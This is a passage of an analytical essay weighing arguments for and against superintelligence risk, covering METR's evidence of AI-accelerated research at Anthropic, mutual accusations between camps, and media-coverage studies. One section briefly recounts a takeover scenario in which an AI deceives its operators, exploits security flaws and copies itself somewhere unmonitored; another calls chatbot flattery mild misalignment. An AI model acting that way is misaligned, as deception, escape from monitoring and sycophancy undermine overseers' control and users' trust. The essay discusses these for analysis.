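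One of Newport's readers went further and argued that superintelligence is impossible. The reader relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. People can sometimes see that such a statement is true, the reader argued, so machines will always need human help. This argument weakens Newport's case. It works only against a machine that never errs and surpasses people at everything, which few people in the dispute mean by superintelligence, and people can't prove every true statement either.

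He assumes that many innovations are still missing and will take a long time to find. Nobody can count them, so the evidence is indirect. Another reader objected that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 but had completely solved it by September. A third replied that benchmarks are neat, self-contained exercises that reveal little about raw intelligence.

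Data from AI companies partly support the third reader's view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with records of real work. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

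These figures depend heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. AI agents are therefore unreliable at long tasks but improving quickly, and the first fact fits Newport's premise better than the second. OpenAI has an interest in seeming capable, but the same report acknowledges that people remain central to the company's research. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

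Newport may be right that superintelligence is many innovations away. That would justify ignoring the risk if those innovations took a century, but much less so if they took ten years. The more disastrous an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Sceptics don't have to prove that superintelligence is impossible, but they need to show more than that it probably isn't near. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly criticizes dismissive responses to AI risk from the standpoint of risk management.

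### The argument from what nobody has observed

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis tried to make a stronger case by looking for evidence of three things he considers necessary for the feared catastrophe: sustained recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI), autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He concluded that nobody had observed any of them in 2023–2025.

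His main point about self-improvement is that people conceived every major architectural advance of the period, while attempts to make AI improve itself produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. He adds that an intelligence explosion should make each improvement cheaper, whereas improvements were getting more expensive. By his figures, yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

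The MMLU comparison is misleading because scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were already near 90% in 2024. Gains on any test shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

El Louadi uses a second chart to argue that there was no sudden acceleration, but this chart has a worse problem. He calculated its line of "observed" progress from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula for how much models should have improved, instead of measuring the models. The line would have looked the same if AI had started inventing better training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used measurements of capability, fitting different curves to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning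 models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so it is not evidence that AI was improving itself.

El Louadi also treats the absence of an intelligence explosion over sixty years as a reason for doubt. But I. J. Good expected an explosion only after someone built a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks. Nobody had done so by 2025, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion by then. Suppose someone gives Good's hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is true, there was a 98% chance of no explosion by 2025. Seeing none should lower their confidence only to about 49.5%.

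El Louadi's argument about misalignment is also weak. He says that chatbots' flattery shows excessive deference, the opposite of the coldly calculating AI in the warnings. But developers want truthful answers, and a system that tells people what they want to hear is optimized for approval instead. Flattery is therefore a mild form of misalignment, though he says nobody has observed the lethal form.

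### A speed-up at one company

A year after El Louadi's paper, METR gathered direct evidence about whether AI speeds up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

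METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, had not caused the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI help explains about 80% of the current acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the help.

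The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR itself said the figure could be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The figure could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

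Other measures from inside the company are even less reliable. Employees guessed in informal votes that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

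Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged they make the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for evaluations but has received access to models and free use of them from the companies it evaluates, and that its team disagreed about some of the findings. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs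 appears to explain much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since companies also spend on staff and experiments, but it weakens the case for crediting AI with most of the gain.

Even so, the assessment undermines El Louadi's claim that progress depends entirely on resources that people control. If AI help explains even half of the speed-up, AI is now contributing to its own improvement.

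METR's assessment does not refute El Louadi's narrower claim about 2023–2025. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and the large contribution from AI came afterwards. METR also did not find a machine redesigning itself without people. Anthropic's staff said that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The assessment was about speed, so it is not evidence that AI will escape control or kill anyone. But El Louadi was wrong to set the possibility aside because it had not been observed by November 2025, as one of the early steps may have begun within a year of that date.

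Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains why a speed-up need not become an explosion. He describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. An explosion requires this loop to be strong enough to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second link is less certain, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A twofold speed-up shows that AI labour can help despite limited computing power, but that limit could still slow progress later. He moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion.

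The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that none of Davidson's limits will matter.

The finding weakens Newport's argument more than El Louadi's historical claim. If people would need twenty years to find the missing innovations, doubling the speed of research would cut that to ten. This applies only if AI is as useful for finding new ideas as it is for well-specified tasks, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In November 2026, METR's evaluators asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did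 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### An ordinary technology

Those results would not have surprised Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Kapoor told reporters so. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which count as "normal" even though they changed the world. The changes took decades because an invention has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories, about forty years after the first power stations.

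Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more of their working time supervising it. They prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, such as better defences against cyberattacks, over attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading.

Some claims in an earlier version of this view have held up better than others. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) described AI as one more step in the decades-long spread of data and mathematics through daily life. He predicted that AI companies would struggle to sustain their rising costs, but spending has grown enormously since then. He also observed that people played a central role in even the most striking examples of autonomous AI. Three years later, OpenAI said almost the same of its own research, although its agents were by then finishing many tasks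 alone.

The premise is that AI changes the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it. That seems right for hospitals, courts and most offices, but much less so for AI companies, which can use their own systems without first persuading outside customers. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. If a dangerous system emerges from this work, slow adoption elsewhere will offer limited protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a system would still need money, equipment and human cooperation to do great harm, and that people can guard all three. Their argument would then depend more on whether those defences hold than on slow adoption.

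The two authors have good reasons to reject the word "dismissal", since they take accidents and misuse seriously and propose policies for them. They also deny that superintelligence is a useful way to think about the danger, and argue that the power people give AI systems matters instead. In their view, even a very capable system could be controllable. They dismiss superintelligence only in the limited sense that they think it needs no special policies beyond those for other AI risks, so it would be unfair to suggest that they don't take the danger seriously.

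### Moral panic and science fiction

In the essay, which his firm a16z published, Andreessen also describes the fear as a "full-blown moral panic" and points to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about new technologies. Elsewhere he compares the feared AI to killer robots in films. President Trump dismissed the concern more bluntly in September 2026, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax."

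Andreessen's version is more careful than the phrase "moral panic" suggests. He admits that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He argues that hysteria inflates what may be a legitimate concern and makes serious problems harder to confront. This criticism of the public's reaction could be right even if the danger is real.

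This is a reason to think the risk is small only if the fear of AI resembles earlier false alarms more than earlier warnings that came true. A collection of scares can't show that it does, because it leaves out the warnings that were right. In 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that adding lead to petrol would slowly poison the public, but companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades. The current alarm is also unusual because some of the people raising it helped to build the technology. They may still be wrong, but they are less like the stereotypical outsider who fears a technology without having seen it.

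The comparison with films is weaker still, because where an idea came from is poor evidence about whether it is true. Robots exterminate humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), written before Good and Bostrom addressed the subject. But H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and physicists reasonably feared real ones in 1939. By late 2026 critics also had to address evidence from outside fiction, including the Hugging Face attack and METR's figures.

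### A treaty and a fairy tale

The difference between a warning and a dismissal is clearest when both propose action. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group Control AI, argues for a worldwide ban on systems that could outsmart and overpower people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement shows what such a ban might contain. The table uses Entman's four functions to compare MIRI's proposal with Newport's essay. Newport was answering Anthropic's employees, not MIRI, but both texts address the same question.

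| Function | MIRI: the treaty | Newport: the fairy tale |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Superintelligence could cause human extinction | AI companies' reckless experiments cause cyberattacks and similar harm |
| Cause | Somebody develops superintelligence too early | Companies believe they are about to develop superintelligence, so they ignore the damage they do on the way |
| Moral judgement | Developing superintelligence endangers everyone, so other countries may act to prevent it | The companies are negligent, and outsiders can't expect them to reform themselves |
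| Remedy | Fifteen articles that ban superintelligence, backed by sanctions and, if all else fails, narrow cyber or military operations | Outside intervention to make companies follow ordinary safety practices and build useful products |

Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but he and MIRI both want outsiders to restrain the companies trying to build it. He is therefore closer to MIRI than to Andreessen on immediate policy, although he and Andreessen both reject the warnings of extinction. Classifying people only by whether they believe in superintelligence risk would not show this agreement on policy.

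Newport and MIRI disagree about how much restraint is enough. Newport wants AI research to continue and says that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research centred on very large language models. He does not specify who should intervene or with what powers. MIRI's plan is far more specific, but it would do far more harm if the threat turned out to be imaginary, because governments could impose sanctions on one another, or even attack a data centre, to stop a machine that nobody was able to build. If Newport is wrong, ordinary safety practices might prevent another Hugging Face attack but still fail against a system that can evade them.

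Others reject restraint altogether. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to the Future of Life Institute's statement, calls the proposed ban both futile and potentially dangerous. A ban could be both, for example if it stopped careful developers but not secretive ones. But the argument that a ban would fail is only about the remedy, so someone could accept it and still think superintelligence is likely to kill everyone.

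## What each side says about the other

Much of the public argument over superintelligence is about the people involved. Each side calls the other insulting names and attributes the other's views to money, ambition or faith.

### The labels

| Label | Where it came from | Who uses it, and about whom | Whether those people accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Internet slang of the 2000s for people who expected oil shortages to end industrial society | Critics of the warnings, about anyone who fears an AI catastrophe | Mostly not, though Liron Shapira, who shares the fear, hosts a show called Doom Debates |
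| Decel | Short for "decelerationist"; accelerationists spread it on social media from about 2022 | Accelerationists, about anyone who wants AI slowed | Rarely |
| Cult | An old insult that Marc Andreessen applied to the AI risk movement in his 2023 essay | Opponents of AI safety campaigns, about the campaigners | No |
| Luddite | English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s | Enthusiasts for a technology, about its critics | Some do, such as the journalist Brian Merchant |
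| Accelerationist | Political theory; the critic Benjamin Noys popularized the word around 2010 | Enthusiasts about themselves, and critics about the enthusiasts | Often |
| Reckless | Ordinary English | People who warn of catastrophe, and some sceptics, about AI companies | No |
| Denier | Disputes about the Holocaust and later about climate change | Some people who warn, about those who dismiss the danger | No |

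"Accelerationist" is the only one of these labels that many of its targets chose for themselves. In 2022 a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter named their movement "effective accelerationism", a parody of effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Andreessen endorsed accelerationism in his 2023 manifesto.

The other labels are less accurate. "Doomer" covers both a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Many people called decels do want to slow AI, but few want to slow technology in general. "Denier" suggests that experts have settled the question of superintelligence, as they have the causes of climate change, but they haven't. The original Luddites objected mainly to employers who used machines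 to cut wages, so they had more in common with critics of AI's present harms than with people who fear extinction.

Even mild labels can mislead. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but says that "extreme positions", both optimistic and pessimistic, drive too many debates about AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, however, more than a third gave outcomes such as extinction at least a 10% chance. That view may be wrong, but it is too common among specialists to be called extreme.

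### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups.

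Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that the company had supported California's SB 53, a law whose main requirements apply to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He saw no sense in harming start-ups, because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

This is a good reply about SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law burdens Anthropic and a few rivals of its size or larger. It could still help Anthropic a little, since complying costs less for a company that already does these things.

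OpenAI would have been a better example for Sacks. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, and licences are a classic way for established companies to keep out new ones. But by March 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government for relief from state AI laws. If the company had planned to use regulation to protect itself, it had dropped that plan within two years.

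Andreessen's version of the charge is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to lie. His 2023 essay borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for business. Andreessen thinks the movement for AI regulation contains both kinds of supporter. If he is right, someone who sincerely fears extinction could still help a company that only wants less competition. Someone can test this by looking at who gains from a particular rule, without knowing what its supporters privately believe.

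### Danger as marketing

A second accusation is that frightening people sells AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that AI companies' leaders gain power and money by warning about their own products. In his account, if a company may be building humanity's last invention, investors stop asking when it will make a profit, and its leaders look like the only people who can keep everyone safe. He thinks this explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI. He dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on caution as "elaborate safety theatre".

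As evidence, O'Sullivan describes how OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's purpose "was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The episode is strong evidence that investors and staff could overrule a board whose job was to restrain the company. It is little evidence of whether any of them believed the warnings, because people can think a product is dangerous and still want their shares in it to be worth something.

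O'Sullivan and Sacks also contradict each other. Sacks thinks the warnings lead to too much regulation, while O'Sullivan thinks they help companies get "minimal regulation". O'Sullivan's examples fit Sacks's view better. He mentions that Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models share technical information with the government, and that Britain created a special body to examine extreme risks. (Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) These burdens were modest, but they fell on the companies that O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help.

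In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball accuses the whole industry of imposing the story of extinction on the public. He thinks technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that this led journalists to assume that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, must know best. He is right that building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. But he mentions that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking were giving the same warning years ago, and neither was selling AI. He adds that the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth, which would make their warnings at least partly sincere.

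The timing also counts against the marketing theory. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, long before companies were selling chatbots. Altman was worrying in private before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later released in a court case, he wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. This email is better evidence of sincere concern than a public speech, but it isn't conclusive, because Musk was rich and already afraid of AI. Musk alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Altman had exploited that fear to win his support.

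If talk of danger reliably sold AI, companies would presumably keep talking about it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an article about the Yudkowsky and Soares book, says that chief executives had recently gone quiet about trying to build superintelligence, though their research had not changed much. Their silence suggests that the subject can hurt a company as well as help it. Warnings probably attract some investors and recruits, but they also give governments a reason to intervene.

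Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes bold claims about AI partly to opportunism, but also to vague theory and the worldviews of people working in a field full of unknowns. This more moderate account is easier to believe than one that blames a single plan, and it applies equally to bold promises about AI's benefits.

### Fear of AI as a religion

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares going to a conference on artificial general intelligence as a sceptic to attending "a church service for someone else's faith." O'Sullivan writes of "prophets" and compares the early literature on superintelligence to medieval theology. He considers that literature brilliant and intricate but disconnected from how engineers develop AI.

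Many warnings about AI resemble apocalyptic prophecies, but the resemblance is poor evidence that they are false. An account published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, describes how such prophecies usually go. People are unhappy with the world, and a prophet warns of a cataclysm and urges them to prepare. A time of suffering follows, which usually only the worthy survive, and finally humanity's existence is at stake. An accurate warning about an approaching asteroid would follow a similar pattern, and some warnings about climate change already do. The optimists have their own version, in which AI saves the world, and Andreessen's manifesto repeats "We believe" like a creed.

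In a 2023 interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), Andreessen argued that claims about AI causing extinction are religious speculation rather than science because they offer no testable hypothesis. He also found them contradictory, saying they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a coding error or blind rule-following could make it go wrong.

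Yudkowsky had given the same interviewer a fairly specific sequence of events. An AI learns to deceive the people running it, finds security flaws in computers connected to the internet, copies itself somewhere unmonitored, and improves until it can kill everyone. Researchers can test the first steps, and some have. They cannot safely test the last step, so Andreessen is right about that one but not the earlier ones. A machine could also understand what people want and still pursue something else, as a clever fraudster does, so the contradiction is only apparent.

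Salvaggio's most useful evidence is that, in policy discussions he has seen, people who raise doubts about superintelligence first apologize for sounding like sceptics, which seems to earn them credibility. If that is common, a group may look more united than it is, and outsiders should give less weight to its apparent agreement. This is one sceptic's experience, but he rejects the idea that fear of AI is a swindle, writing that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds."

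### Dismissal as a way to protect profits

People who warn of catastrophe reply with a similar accusation, that companies and investors dismiss the danger because taking it seriously would be expensive. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) gives the most careful treatment of this idea. Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, noted in its *October Newsletter* that AI and global warming are both risks that highly profitable industries do much to create.

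He distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicized scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. The model for the second kind is the tobacco companies' campaign of doubt about smoking and cancer, which historians call the tobacco strategy. Other companies later used it for acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. They only had to keep the question open, not prove that a product was safe.

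Baum thought the strategy might work even better for superintelligence. Some of the people best able to judge the danger would be building the technology, as if tobacco farmers were the experts on cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical for honest reasons, and companies could quote them. The doubt would be hard to remove because nobody can observe superintelligence before it exists. Firms such as Google and Facebook also run the services where much of the public gets its information.

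He also described politicized scepticism unrelated to selling products. AI researchers had lost funding after earlier promises failed, as when a critical report in 1973 led the British government to cut its support. Some of them might therefore play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation.

Baum found only hints of politicized scepticism in 2018, such as dismissive remarks by the heads of technology companies, and no advertising campaigns or other expensive efforts. He judged that much of the scepticism was honest debate, and that one statement could have both honest and political motives. A survey had found 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, only two of which dismissed the risks. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and allowed that politicized scepticism might do some good if it prevented harmful regulation.

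The prediction has come partly true, most clearly about money. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who oppose strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Personal attacks, which Baum thought rare in 2018, are now routine.

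But the group has mostly not tried to spread doubt about the science. It mainly argues that different laws in every state would slow American companies and help China, which could be true even if AI is very dangerous. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules.

The comparison with tobacco also fails because the heads of cigarette companies never signed a statement that their product might wipe out humanity, as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did in 2023. Baum had earlier suggested that AI companies might express concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their solar panels. Historians also learned what tobacco companies really thought from internal documents that eventually came out. No comparable documents have shown that Andreessen, or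 any other prominent person who dismisses superintelligence risk, privately believes in it.

### Baum's proposals against misinformation

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) discusses what people could do about false claims. Its clearest example comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence and called the idea "barely coherent". There were dozens of such projects, including one at Pinker's university.

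Baum would rather prevent false information than correct it, because it is hard to remove from memory. In one experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still named the chemicals when they explained the fire.

Baum would start by educating people the public listens to, much as climate scientists have briefed television weather forecasters. He would also try to make false claims damage a person's reputation. Researchers once wrote to randomly selected US state legislators, warning of the damage fact-checkers could do to them, and those legislators then made fewer false statements. Employees could pressure their own companies, as Google's staff did over a military project in 2018. Baum would also encourage journalists to cover open questions, such as what governments should do, instead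 of staging debates about settled facts. He doubted that the law would help much, because the US government's case against the tobacco companies took ten years and AI changes faster than that.

For claims that have already spread, he recommends building expert agreement and publicizing it, warning people about false claims before they encounter them, and explaining in detail why a claim is wrong. He also suggests starting with something the listener values, for example by acknowledging the field's impressive achievements to an AI researcher before explaining why superintelligence is still worth worrying about. He would use the same approach with people who already fear superintelligence, since they may be just as attached to their beliefs.

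Baum warned against simply saying that a claim is false, because repeating it might strengthen belief in it, but later experiments have mostly failed to find that effect. He also defines misinformation very broadly. In his view, superintelligence either will or will not be built, so one side of that debate must be spreading misinformation, even though nobody yet knows which. This definition is logically consistent but a bad guide to action. Punishing people's reputations is reasonable when they deny the existence of projects that anyone can look up, but doing the same over open questions would punish honest guesses and probably produce more name-calling.

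### What the two sides actually disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find where opposing arguments diverge. They used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third combined the summaries. The models then broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated, which produced 1,943 conclusions.

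Of these, 209 concerned extinction or similar risks, with 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as having incompatible conclusions. For each of those pairs, they searched for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often each kind of claim appeared in the arguments with how often it was a root of disagreement.

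| Kind of claim | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI more useful also makes it easier to control | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Past technologies led people to develop countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
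| Definition | A claim that nobody can test is speculation | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The two sides differ mainly over how AI works and what will happen, and much less over facts or values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration found that forecasts and causal beliefs mattered more than values.

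Koçak and colleagues cannot say how often the disagreement concerns motives, because none of their five categories covers accusations about an opponent and they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Guests talking to a friendly interviewer for three hours also have less reason to accuse anyone than people arguing on X do. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against model-written summaries and did not check the comparisons between speakers.

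Across all the AI topics discussed, speakers from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. This is roughly what one would expect if financial interests encourage people to dismiss risks, and it fits poorly with the idea that the industry promotes fear to sell its products. But the difference may also arise because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to take jobs in the industry.

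### What a motive can show

None of these accusations, even if true, would settle whether AI is dangerous. A company that warns about superintelligence to hurt its competitors may still be right, and so may an investor who dismisses the danger to protect a fortune. Motives hardly matter when someone gives reasons that others can check, because the reasons are equally good or bad whoever gives them.

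Speakers' motives matter when they ask to be believed without giving reasons. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If a speaker would be equally likely to warn about it whether or not it was real, the warning is not evidence and the listener should stay at 10%. If the speaker would be five times as likely to give the warning if the danger was real, the listener should move to about 36%. Speakers who lose something by talking are usually closer to the second case. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Their resignations are good evidence that they mean what they say, though sincere people are often mistaken.

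Many of the best-known statements in this dispute are testimony of this kind. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk and Andreessen's confidence that people will stay in control are both personal judgements. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic depends partly on trust, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence. Readers can check METR's published reasoning, but to judge the rest they have to consider what METR and Anthropic stood to gain.

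## How news media report the two positions

Until the summer of 2026, only a small share of news about AI mentioned catastrophe. Most articles were about products, companies, jobs and problems that AI was already causing. Journalists quoted people from the AI industry more than anyone else, and favourable articles generally outnumbered unfavourable ones.

Researchers usually record whether an article presents AI favourably or unfavourably, and rarely whether it warns about superintelligence or dismisses the concern. An article praising a new medical chatbot is favourable, but it ignores superintelligence risk rather than dismissing it. Reports of a chatbot getting its sums wrong support the sceptical view that superintelligence is far off, even though they are unfavourable to AI.

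### How often catastrophe appears

People who work in technology often complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that several of them have told him this privately.

The largest count gives the complaint little support. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected online English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned at least one of 41 keywords related to AI. After filtering out company blogs and unsuitable outlets, and losing many articles to paywalls, they had 42,853 articles from 168 outlets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found harms or risks in 16,312 of these. It then sorted the harms into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand on 1,060 examples. An article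 could fall into several categories.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the articles that reported harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, manipulated elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
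| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk appears in about 2.8% of all the AI articles, so someone who read one a day would come across it roughly once every five weeks.

The figure is approximate. GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders, with an average score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the examples that people had identified. Even if it missed three in ten articles about existential risk and never applied the label wrongly, the true share would be only about 4%. The loose keyword rule probably matters more. An article that mentions ChatGPT in passing is unlikely to discuss extinction, so the share among articles mainly about AI could be higher.

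The emphasis on existential risk also varied by region and politics. It appeared in 9.0% of the European articles that reported harms, and was least common in African articles. Outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check rates as right-biased mentioned it more often than left-biased ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at such differences by comparing the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Both studies used the same news database and covered the same months, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Of 31,252 articles, 12,385 reported harms. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from an existing list, the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its labels matched the human coders' labels much more closely, with an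 agreement score of 0.90.

Differences in national priorities were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles mentioning misuse by criminals, propagandists and others ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

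Extinction has no category of its own in this list and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. That figure is not the share about catastrophe, because the category combines warnings about AI that is too powerful with complaints about AI that doesn't work. Within the category, right-biased American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones wrote about weak and unreliable systems, such as chatbots with guardrails that break easily.

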